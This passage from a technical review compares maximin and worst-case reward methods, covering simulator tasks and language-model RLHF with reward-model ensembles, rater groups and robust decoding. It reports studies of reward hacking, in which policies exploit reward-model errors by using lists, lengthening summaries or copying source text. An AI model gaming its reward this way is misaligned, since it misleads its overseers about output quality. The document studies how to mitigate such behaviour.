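The Mountain Car test also seems easier than intended. In the standard version of the task, actions lie between −1 and 1, so the training range of 1 already penalizes every action. Under those limits, wider ranges change nothing and narrower ones only remove penalties, so no test reward function is harsher than the training one. Ant is a harder test because a robot that walks two units off the centre line receives no penalty under the training range of 1, but a penalty of 4 per step when the range widens to 4.

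### A set of policies for the worst reward function

In *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prepare several policies in advance. Once the reward function is known, the agent follows the stored policy with the highest return. Each reward function is a weighted sum w·φ of d known features, where w can be any vector of length at most 1. A policy's return is w·ψ, where ψ is the vector of its average discounted features.

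The algorithm builds the set one policy at a time:

1. Train a policy for a random w.
2. Find the w under which the best stored policy does worst. This is a small convex problem.
3. Train a new policy for that w with any reinforcement-learning method.
4. If the new policy beats the stored ones under that w, add it to the set and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that each new policy strictly raises the worst case. Although the agent sees the reward function before it chooses, strong duality applies here too, since the reward set is convex:

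$$\min_{\|w\|\le1}\ \max_i\ w\cdot\psi_i\;=\;-\min_{\lambda}\Big\|\sum_i\lambda_i\psi_i\Big\|_2$$

where the λᵢ are the probabilities in a random mixture of the stored policies. The right side is the worst case of the best mixture, which needs no knowledge of w. (It is also Gadot and colleagues' formula with a nominal reward of zero and α = 1, applied to features.) If the training in step 3 finds a truly optimal policy each time, the algorithm stops only when this mixture is a maximin policy. A neural network that fails to learn would also stop it, and the two cases look the same from outside.

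Knowing w helps under all the other reward functions. Any fixed policy averages zero over random directions of w, because its results under w and −w cancel. In a grid world, the set reached an average of 0.07 with two policies and 0.1 with four. Sets whose policies were each trained on a random w, or on one feature at a time, needed four policies to reach 0.07 and seven or nine to reach 0.1.

In the main grid-world test, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with four types of item. Exactly one of five features is active in each cell, so the entries of ψ are non-negative and add up to 1. Such a vector has a length of at least 1/√5, so no set of policies can have a worst case above −1/√5 (about −0.447). The learned set reached this bound.

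Zahavy and colleagues also ran the algorithm on six simulated bodies, including a cheetah, a fish and a walker, with 10 seeds. The features were the bodies' positions and velocities, 3 to 24 numbers per body, and each policy trained for two million steps. Worst-case performance improved as the set of policies grew, and the policies moved in clearly different ways. No bound is known for these tasks, so performance could have levelled off well below the optimum.

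### Averaging, estimating and taking the minimum

Averaging the parameters of neural networks cannot replace averaging occupancy measures, because two networks can compute the same policy with their internal units in a different order, and the average of their parameters may compute a different policy. Storing old networks and drawing one at random can take little memory. The traffic network has 6,852 parameters, so 1,000 saved copies would take about 27 megabytes. Park and colleagues' 2024 algorithm returns only its final network.

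The adversary also needs up-to-date estimates of all K returns. If the program records all the rewards, one episode can supply a sample of every return, so adding reward functions need not require more episodes. But the policy keeps changing, so estimates from old episodes become outdated. If each reward function belongs to a separate task, a task with a small weight may get too few episodes to keep its estimate current. The algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) keeps every task's sampling probability above a fixed minimum, although its convergence proof doesn't require this minimum.

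Taking the minimum of noisy estimates introduces a downward bias. Suppose four true returns are equal and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The lowest estimate is 1.03σ too low on average, or 2.5σ too low with 100 reward functions. If a road's return had a standard deviation of 300 between episodes and we averaged 32 episodes, σ would be 53 and the bias for four roads would be about 55.

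The minimum of several noisy return estimates is too low on average, and this bias is largest when the true returns are nearly equal, which is the goal of maximin training. The bias almost disappears for an agent with one return far below the others, so comparing noisy minimums slightly favours the unbalanced agent. A simple check is to find the worst reward function with one batch of episodes and estimate its return with another. That estimate is too high on average, if anything, because the first batch may pick the wrong function. The true minimum therefore lies between the averages of the two estimates.

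This problem affects weight updates less. A gradient step uses the return vector itself, so errors that average zero cancel over many small steps. They stop cancelling when the adversary reacts strongly to each estimate, as in Byeon and colleagues' update when τ_w is small.

### Distance from the exact optimum

None of these studies reports how a neural-network policy compares with the optimum of the linear program. In some tests, the best possible result is known in another way.

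| Study | Task | Best possible result | Learned result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byeon and colleagues | Random problems with two states, policies stored as tables | Computed exactly | Close to it |
| Park and colleagues, 2024 | Maze | (1, 3) | (0.96, 2.88) |
| Park and colleagues, 2024 | Traffic and conservation | Unknown | Lowest returns of −1,455 and 27 |
| Gadot and colleagues | Random problems with 5 to 15 states | Computable, but not reported | Better than the rectangular method |
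| Zahavy and colleagues | Grid world | −1/√d | Reached it |
| Zahavy and colleagues | Six simulated bodies | Unknown | Improved as the set grew |

Gadot and colleagues could easily have made the comparison. Their largest random problem has 75 state-action pairs, and standard software can quickly solve the convex problem of maximizing the nominal return minus α‖μ‖₂ under the flow constraints. The comparison would have shown how much of the difference between their two methods came from the uncertainty sets and how much from the training.

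We can't write such a program for a simulator without a transition table. We also can't compute the usual certificate, because its upper bound requires the best possible return under some weights. We could train a network on the weights learned in the traffic task, but its return may be below the best possible one, and so may also be below the maximin value.

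## Experiments with language models trained on several reward models

A language model, unlike a robot in a simulator, does not have to learn how its environment responds to its actions. It writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token it chooses is always added to the text. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the start distribution is the distribution of prompts. Only the rewards are uncertain, which is the favourable case for worst-case planning.

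The reward usually comes at the end of the response. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) gives zero reward for every token until the response is complete, when a reward model scores the whole text. Responses have limited length, so no discounting is necessary. Every state contains its own history, so a policy that depends only on the current state can already use the full history and the time step.

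The occupancy measure then reduces to the probability of each complete response to each prompt. The linear program for a finite reward set still applies, but it has an unknown for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ responses of 100 tokens, which is too many to solve the program exactly.

### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Reward models usually come from comparisons. A rater sees two responses to a prompt and picks one, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the rater picks response y₁ over y₂ with probability e^r(y₁)/(e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)). Training finds the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then fine-tunes the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. For several reward functions, the maximin version is

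$$\max_\pi\ \min_i\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r_i(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where x is the prompt, y the response and π_ref the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

The KL term is strictly convex in the output distribution, so the objective is strictly concave and has only one solution. Swapping the maximum and the minimum shows its form:

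$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_x(w)},\qquad w\ \text{minimizes}\ \ \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\ln Z_x(w)$$

Z_x(w) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Finding the weights is a convex problem in only K variables, as Son and colleagues show for the version they solve at each decoding step.

Without the penalty, many policies can tie as best responses to the least-favourable weights, and some of them may not be maximin, as in the coin example. With the penalty, the best response to those weights is unique and is the maximin policy. It is therefore enough to optimize a single reward function averaged with those weights, without mixing several policies. The resulting policy is still randomized, because it gives positive probability to every response that the original model might write.

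Suppose one group of users gets a reward of 1 from response A, another gets 1 from response B, and the original model writes A 80% of the time. Fine-tuning on the plain average of the two rewards leaves that rate at 80%. With a penalty strength of β = 0.5, the maximin policy writes each response half the time, with weights of 0.15 and 0.85 on the two groups. With β = 1, the second group has all the weight, but the model still writes A about 60% of the time. A strong penalty can therefore leave one group with a lower reward because the original model favored the other group's response.

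### Three places to take the minimum

Studies of "worst-case" rewards for language models differ in when the adversary picks the reward function. It can pick one for each response, one for each prompt, or one for all prompts together. Leaving out the penalty, the three objectives satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y\min_i r_i(x,y)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\min_i\mathbb{E}_y\,r_i(x,y)\ \le\ \min_i\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y\,r_i(x,y)$$

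An example with two equally likely prompts separates them. The pairs are the rewards for two groups.

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

| Minimum taken over | Best policy | Lowest group average |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over all prompts | Always A | 2 |
| Averages for each prompt | A with probability 3/7, otherwise B | 1.71 |
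| Each response | Always C | 1 |

Taking the minimum for each response gives an ordinary problem with one reward function, which assigns each text the lowest score that any of the reward functions gives it. This is also the problem for the rectangular hull, because only complete texts earn rewards and each text is a separate state. An adversary that can choose the reward function separately in every state can therefore choose it separately for every response.

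The appropriate version depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the reward functions belong to groups of people who each send many prompts, the minimum of averages makes sense, because a good answer to one prompt can make up for a poor answer to another. If they are several noisy estimates of one true reward function, the minimum of averages is dangerous. Suppose one estimate gives 10 to one kind of nonsense and 0 to a second kind, another estimate does the reverse, and both give 3 to a good answer. An equal mix of the two kinds of nonsense averages 5 under both estimates, so it beats the good answer. Taking the minimum for each response gives both kinds of nonsense 0 and the good answer 3.

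### The minimum of an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same purpose, usually with different random seeds, in the hope that they make different mistakes. A policy trained hard against one reward model tends to exploit that model's errors, so the score it receives keeps rising while the true quality of its outputs falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

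Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested using the lowest score from five reward models as the reward. Their policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the main reward models had 44 million each. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It labelled the training comparisons and scored the final responses, so the experimenters knew the "true" reward. They ran the main experiments twice, once with the original labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among raters.

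The experiments compared the minimum of the reward models' scores with their mean and with their mean minus a multiple of their variance, and optimized each in two ways. One of these, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, all three ensemble methods beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. When the labels were noisy, optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization, but optimizing the other two did not.

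The other method was PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. With PPO, optimizing the minimum score across the reward models reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion when the training data were human comparisons. They trained T5 reward models of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, for summarizing Reddit posts, for helpful dialogue and for factual summaries of news. In some ensembles, the five members shared one pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In others, the members also had different pretraining seeds, and these ensembles were more diverse and worked better.

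The table gives their win rates for ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the best-of-n response higher than an ordinary one, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue.

| Score used to choose | Reddit summaries, smallest reward models | Reddit summaries, largest | Dialogue, smallest | Dialogue, largest |
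|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Mean of five | 72.1 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum of five | 72.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 79.2 |

Taking the minimum over the reward models beat using a single one in every setting, but it beat the mean only for summaries with small reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues judged it inferior overall and left it out of their tables of reinforcement-learning results. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Coste and colleagues used an n about 200 times larger and added noise to the labels. Both changes give the policy more errors to exploit, so taking the minimum helps more.

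The more serious problem is that all five reward models can be wrong in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such cases with ensembles that averaged their members' scores:

- The dialogue model wrote lists in about half of its answers, although only about 8% of the answers in the training comparisons had that format.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied longer passages from the original post.
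- Factual news summaries became shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so taking the minimum would not have protected against them. A maximin policy's guarantee covers only the reward functions in the set and their weighted averages, and a set of five reward models that share a bias does not contain the true reward function.

The mean minus the standard deviation is itself a worst case, over a smaller set. Let the adversary choose weights w on K reward models, but limit its distance from equal weights to Σ(wᵢ − 1/K)²/(1/K) ≤ ρ, a χ² distance. Its lowest weighted average is then

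$$\text{mean}-\sqrt{\rho}\times\text{standard deviation}$$

provided that this doesn't require negative weights. *DARC* (2026) uses this equivalence to choose among responses when people's preferences differ. The proviso matters. If four models score a response 0 and one scores it 5, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so with ρ = 1 the formula gives −1, which is lower than any of the five scores.

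Training five separate reward models takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one shared network several output heads, and reports that in initial experiments this worked as well as a full ensemble while using less memory and time. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), others have fine-tuned small add-on modules (LoRA) for each member, which resisted reward hacking better than separate linear heads. It also describes work that averages the reward models' parameters. All of these methods start from shared pretraining, so they probably share its biases too.

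### Reward functions for groups of raters

When raters disagree, pooling their comparisons averages their preferences in proportion to their numbers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how far the resulting model falls short of one tailored to a particular group. The bound grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. The paper calls this an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward, but that reading is too strong. With the KL penalty, the maximin policy is itself the best policy for a single reward function, the average of the groups' reward functions under the least-favourable weights. Pooling picks the wrong weights for that average. If the groups' preferences conflict, the maximin policy also falls short of the model that each group would have chosen for itself.

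Their algorithm first has to find the groups:

1. Start with one reward model for each presumed group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Estimate the average reward of the current language model for each group, take a PPO step for the lowest group, and repeat.

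Step 4 optimizes the minimum of averages over prompts. *MPO* (2025) points out that this objective is the usual weighted sum of rewards with an extra minimization over the weights.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Fine-tuning on the pooled data produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two goals hardly conflict, as in the maze from the simulator experiments, so the test gives little evidence about trade-offs.

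The larger test used Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three datasets that each combined two groups of raters. GPT-4 simulated the raters by following a written description of each group's preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted every rater into the right group. GPT-4 also judged the results by comparing responses with the original model's on 50 prompts.

| Dataset | MaxMin-RLHF, lower group | Pooled 1:1, lower group | Pooled 10:1, lower group | Average of both groups, in the same order |
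|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 | 52.0 | 45.1 | 58.8, 54.0, 50.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 46.0 | 55.3, 53.9, 50.0 |
| P3 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 | 56.7, 54.2, 50.5 |

MaxMin-RLHF also had higher average win rates than the baselines. A method that gives up average performance to raise the minimum shouldn't beat a well-trained baseline on the average. With 50 prompts, though, one win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so its lead of 0.8 to 5.5 points over the balanced baseline may be chance. Its lead over the 10:1 baseline is larger, but the raters for MaxMin-RLHF were apparently mixed evenly, so it also had better data in that comparison. The clearest evidence is that a pooled reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing, as the mixture went from 1:1 to 10:1.

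The algorithm compares the groups' estimated rewards directly, but these have arbitrary zero points. The Bradley–Terry model determines only differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding any constant to all rewards for that prompt fits the data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed that this makes the minimum across reward models meaningless, so they trained their models to keep the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero. The scale of the rewards also matters, because raters who choose inconsistently produce rewards with a small range. Which group looks worst off therefore depends partly on how consistent its raters are.

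Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without reward models. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which solves the formula for π* for the reward. With one reward function, r(x,y) equals β ln(π*/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model makes it possible to train the language model directly on the comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues compute the average loss for each group and minimize the largest. Their algorithm uses multiplicative updates to raise the weights of groups with high losses. If only the last layer of the network changes, the loss is convex in its parameters, and they prove that the averaged parameters approach the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

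This problem differs from maximin because Ramesh and colleagues include the group's name in the prompt. The model can then answer each group differently, and a flexible enough model could be optimal for all groups at once. Focusing on the worst group helps only when data or model capacity is limited.

Ramesh and colleagues ran their main experiment on Gemma with 2 billion parameters, using a survey of opinions in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan with 309 to 712 questions for each country. The most popular answer in a country counted as the preferred one. Over five seeds, their method achieved a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than the same training without group weights. The test sets were small, with about 31 questions for China. The method also usually did better on synthetic data with two groups, but in some settings a version with a squared loss overfitted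 and chose worse actions than its ordinary counterpart. They say that their approach offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

### Worst-case weights while the model writes

Son and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and steer it as it writes. For each objective they train a value function, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response on the assumption that the original model will complete it. The model then writes in blocks of 16 tokens:

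1. Draw 16 candidate blocks from the original model.
2. Predict every objective's final reward for each candidate.
3. Search for the weights that minimize the penalized objective.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest weighted prediction, and start again.

The minimum is over expected rewards, separately for each prompt and each block. Since the weights change from block to block, the method replans at each block, and the resulting policy may not be the best one for the prompt as a whole.

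The algorithm also departs from the theory in two ways. The proof is for a randomized policy, but step 4 always takes the top candidate, which can have a worst case of 0 when candidates tie, as in the coin example. The printed formula for step 3 weights each candidate by its probability under the original model, but the candidates are already drawn from that model, so their probability is counted twice. If the code follows the formula, the most probable block has far too much influence on the weights.

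With Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and two objectives, harmlessness and helpfulness, Son and colleagues measured a worst-case win rate: how often the lower of a response's two scores beat the lower score of the original model's response. That is a minimum for each response, which isn't what the method optimizes. GPT-4o gave the scores in this comparison:

| Method | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
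| Worst-case weights while writing | 59.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on the responses of the method above | 57.9% |
| Equal weights while writing | 57.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on the average reward | 54.6% |
| DPO on the average reward | 52.8% |

If the judge saw all 1,024 test prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the lead over equal weights is hardly more than noise. The gaps were larger in the reward models' scores, up to 20% in worst-case win rate. The method took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, slightly more than the 3.14 for ordinary steering, while the fine-tuned copy took only 0.32.

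On a dataset with five objectives, training with equal weights improved the other objectives at the expense of safety, while using worst-case weights prevented this. Worst-case weights beat the baselines at four of the five block sizes. They also outperformed equal weights with up to ten objectives, but both methods did worse as the number of objectives rose.

### Learned rewards and an unknown optimum

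The judges in these experiments are mostly models themselves, some of them close relatives of the reward models.

| Study | Reward functions | Minimum taken over | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 5 | Each response | The reward model that made the labels |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 5 | Each response | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and PaLM 2 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 2 | Average rewards over prompts | GPT-4, which also played the raters |
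| Ramesh and colleagues | 5 groups, without explicit rewards | Average losses over each group's questions | Survey answers |
| Son and colleagues | 2 to 10 | Expected rewards for each prompt and block | Reward models and GPT-4o |

A judge that shares a bias with the reward models will miss it. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this when PaLM 2, which was not trained on their comparisons, detected more reward hacking than the reward model that was. Only the survey answers come directly from people, and the survey tests multiple-choice opinions rather than written responses.

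The models are also small by current standards. The largest policy model of stated size has 7 billion parameters, and Coste and colleagues asked for replications with larger models and other datasets. Bigger reward models make fewer errors, but a more capable policy may be better at finding the errors that remain, and these experiments don't show which effect is larger.

The exact optimum is not available in these experiments, but the KL penalty provides an upper bound that the simulator tasks lack. For any weights w, the best penalized worst case is at most β E_x ln Z_x(w). Z_x(w) is an average over the original model's responses, so it can be estimated by sampling. This works when β is large. When β is small, a few rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average, and a sample usually misses them, which makes the estimate too low to serve as a bound. Even a tight bound would concern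 only the learned reward functions, so a policy could reach it and still have faults those functions miss, such as using lists too often.
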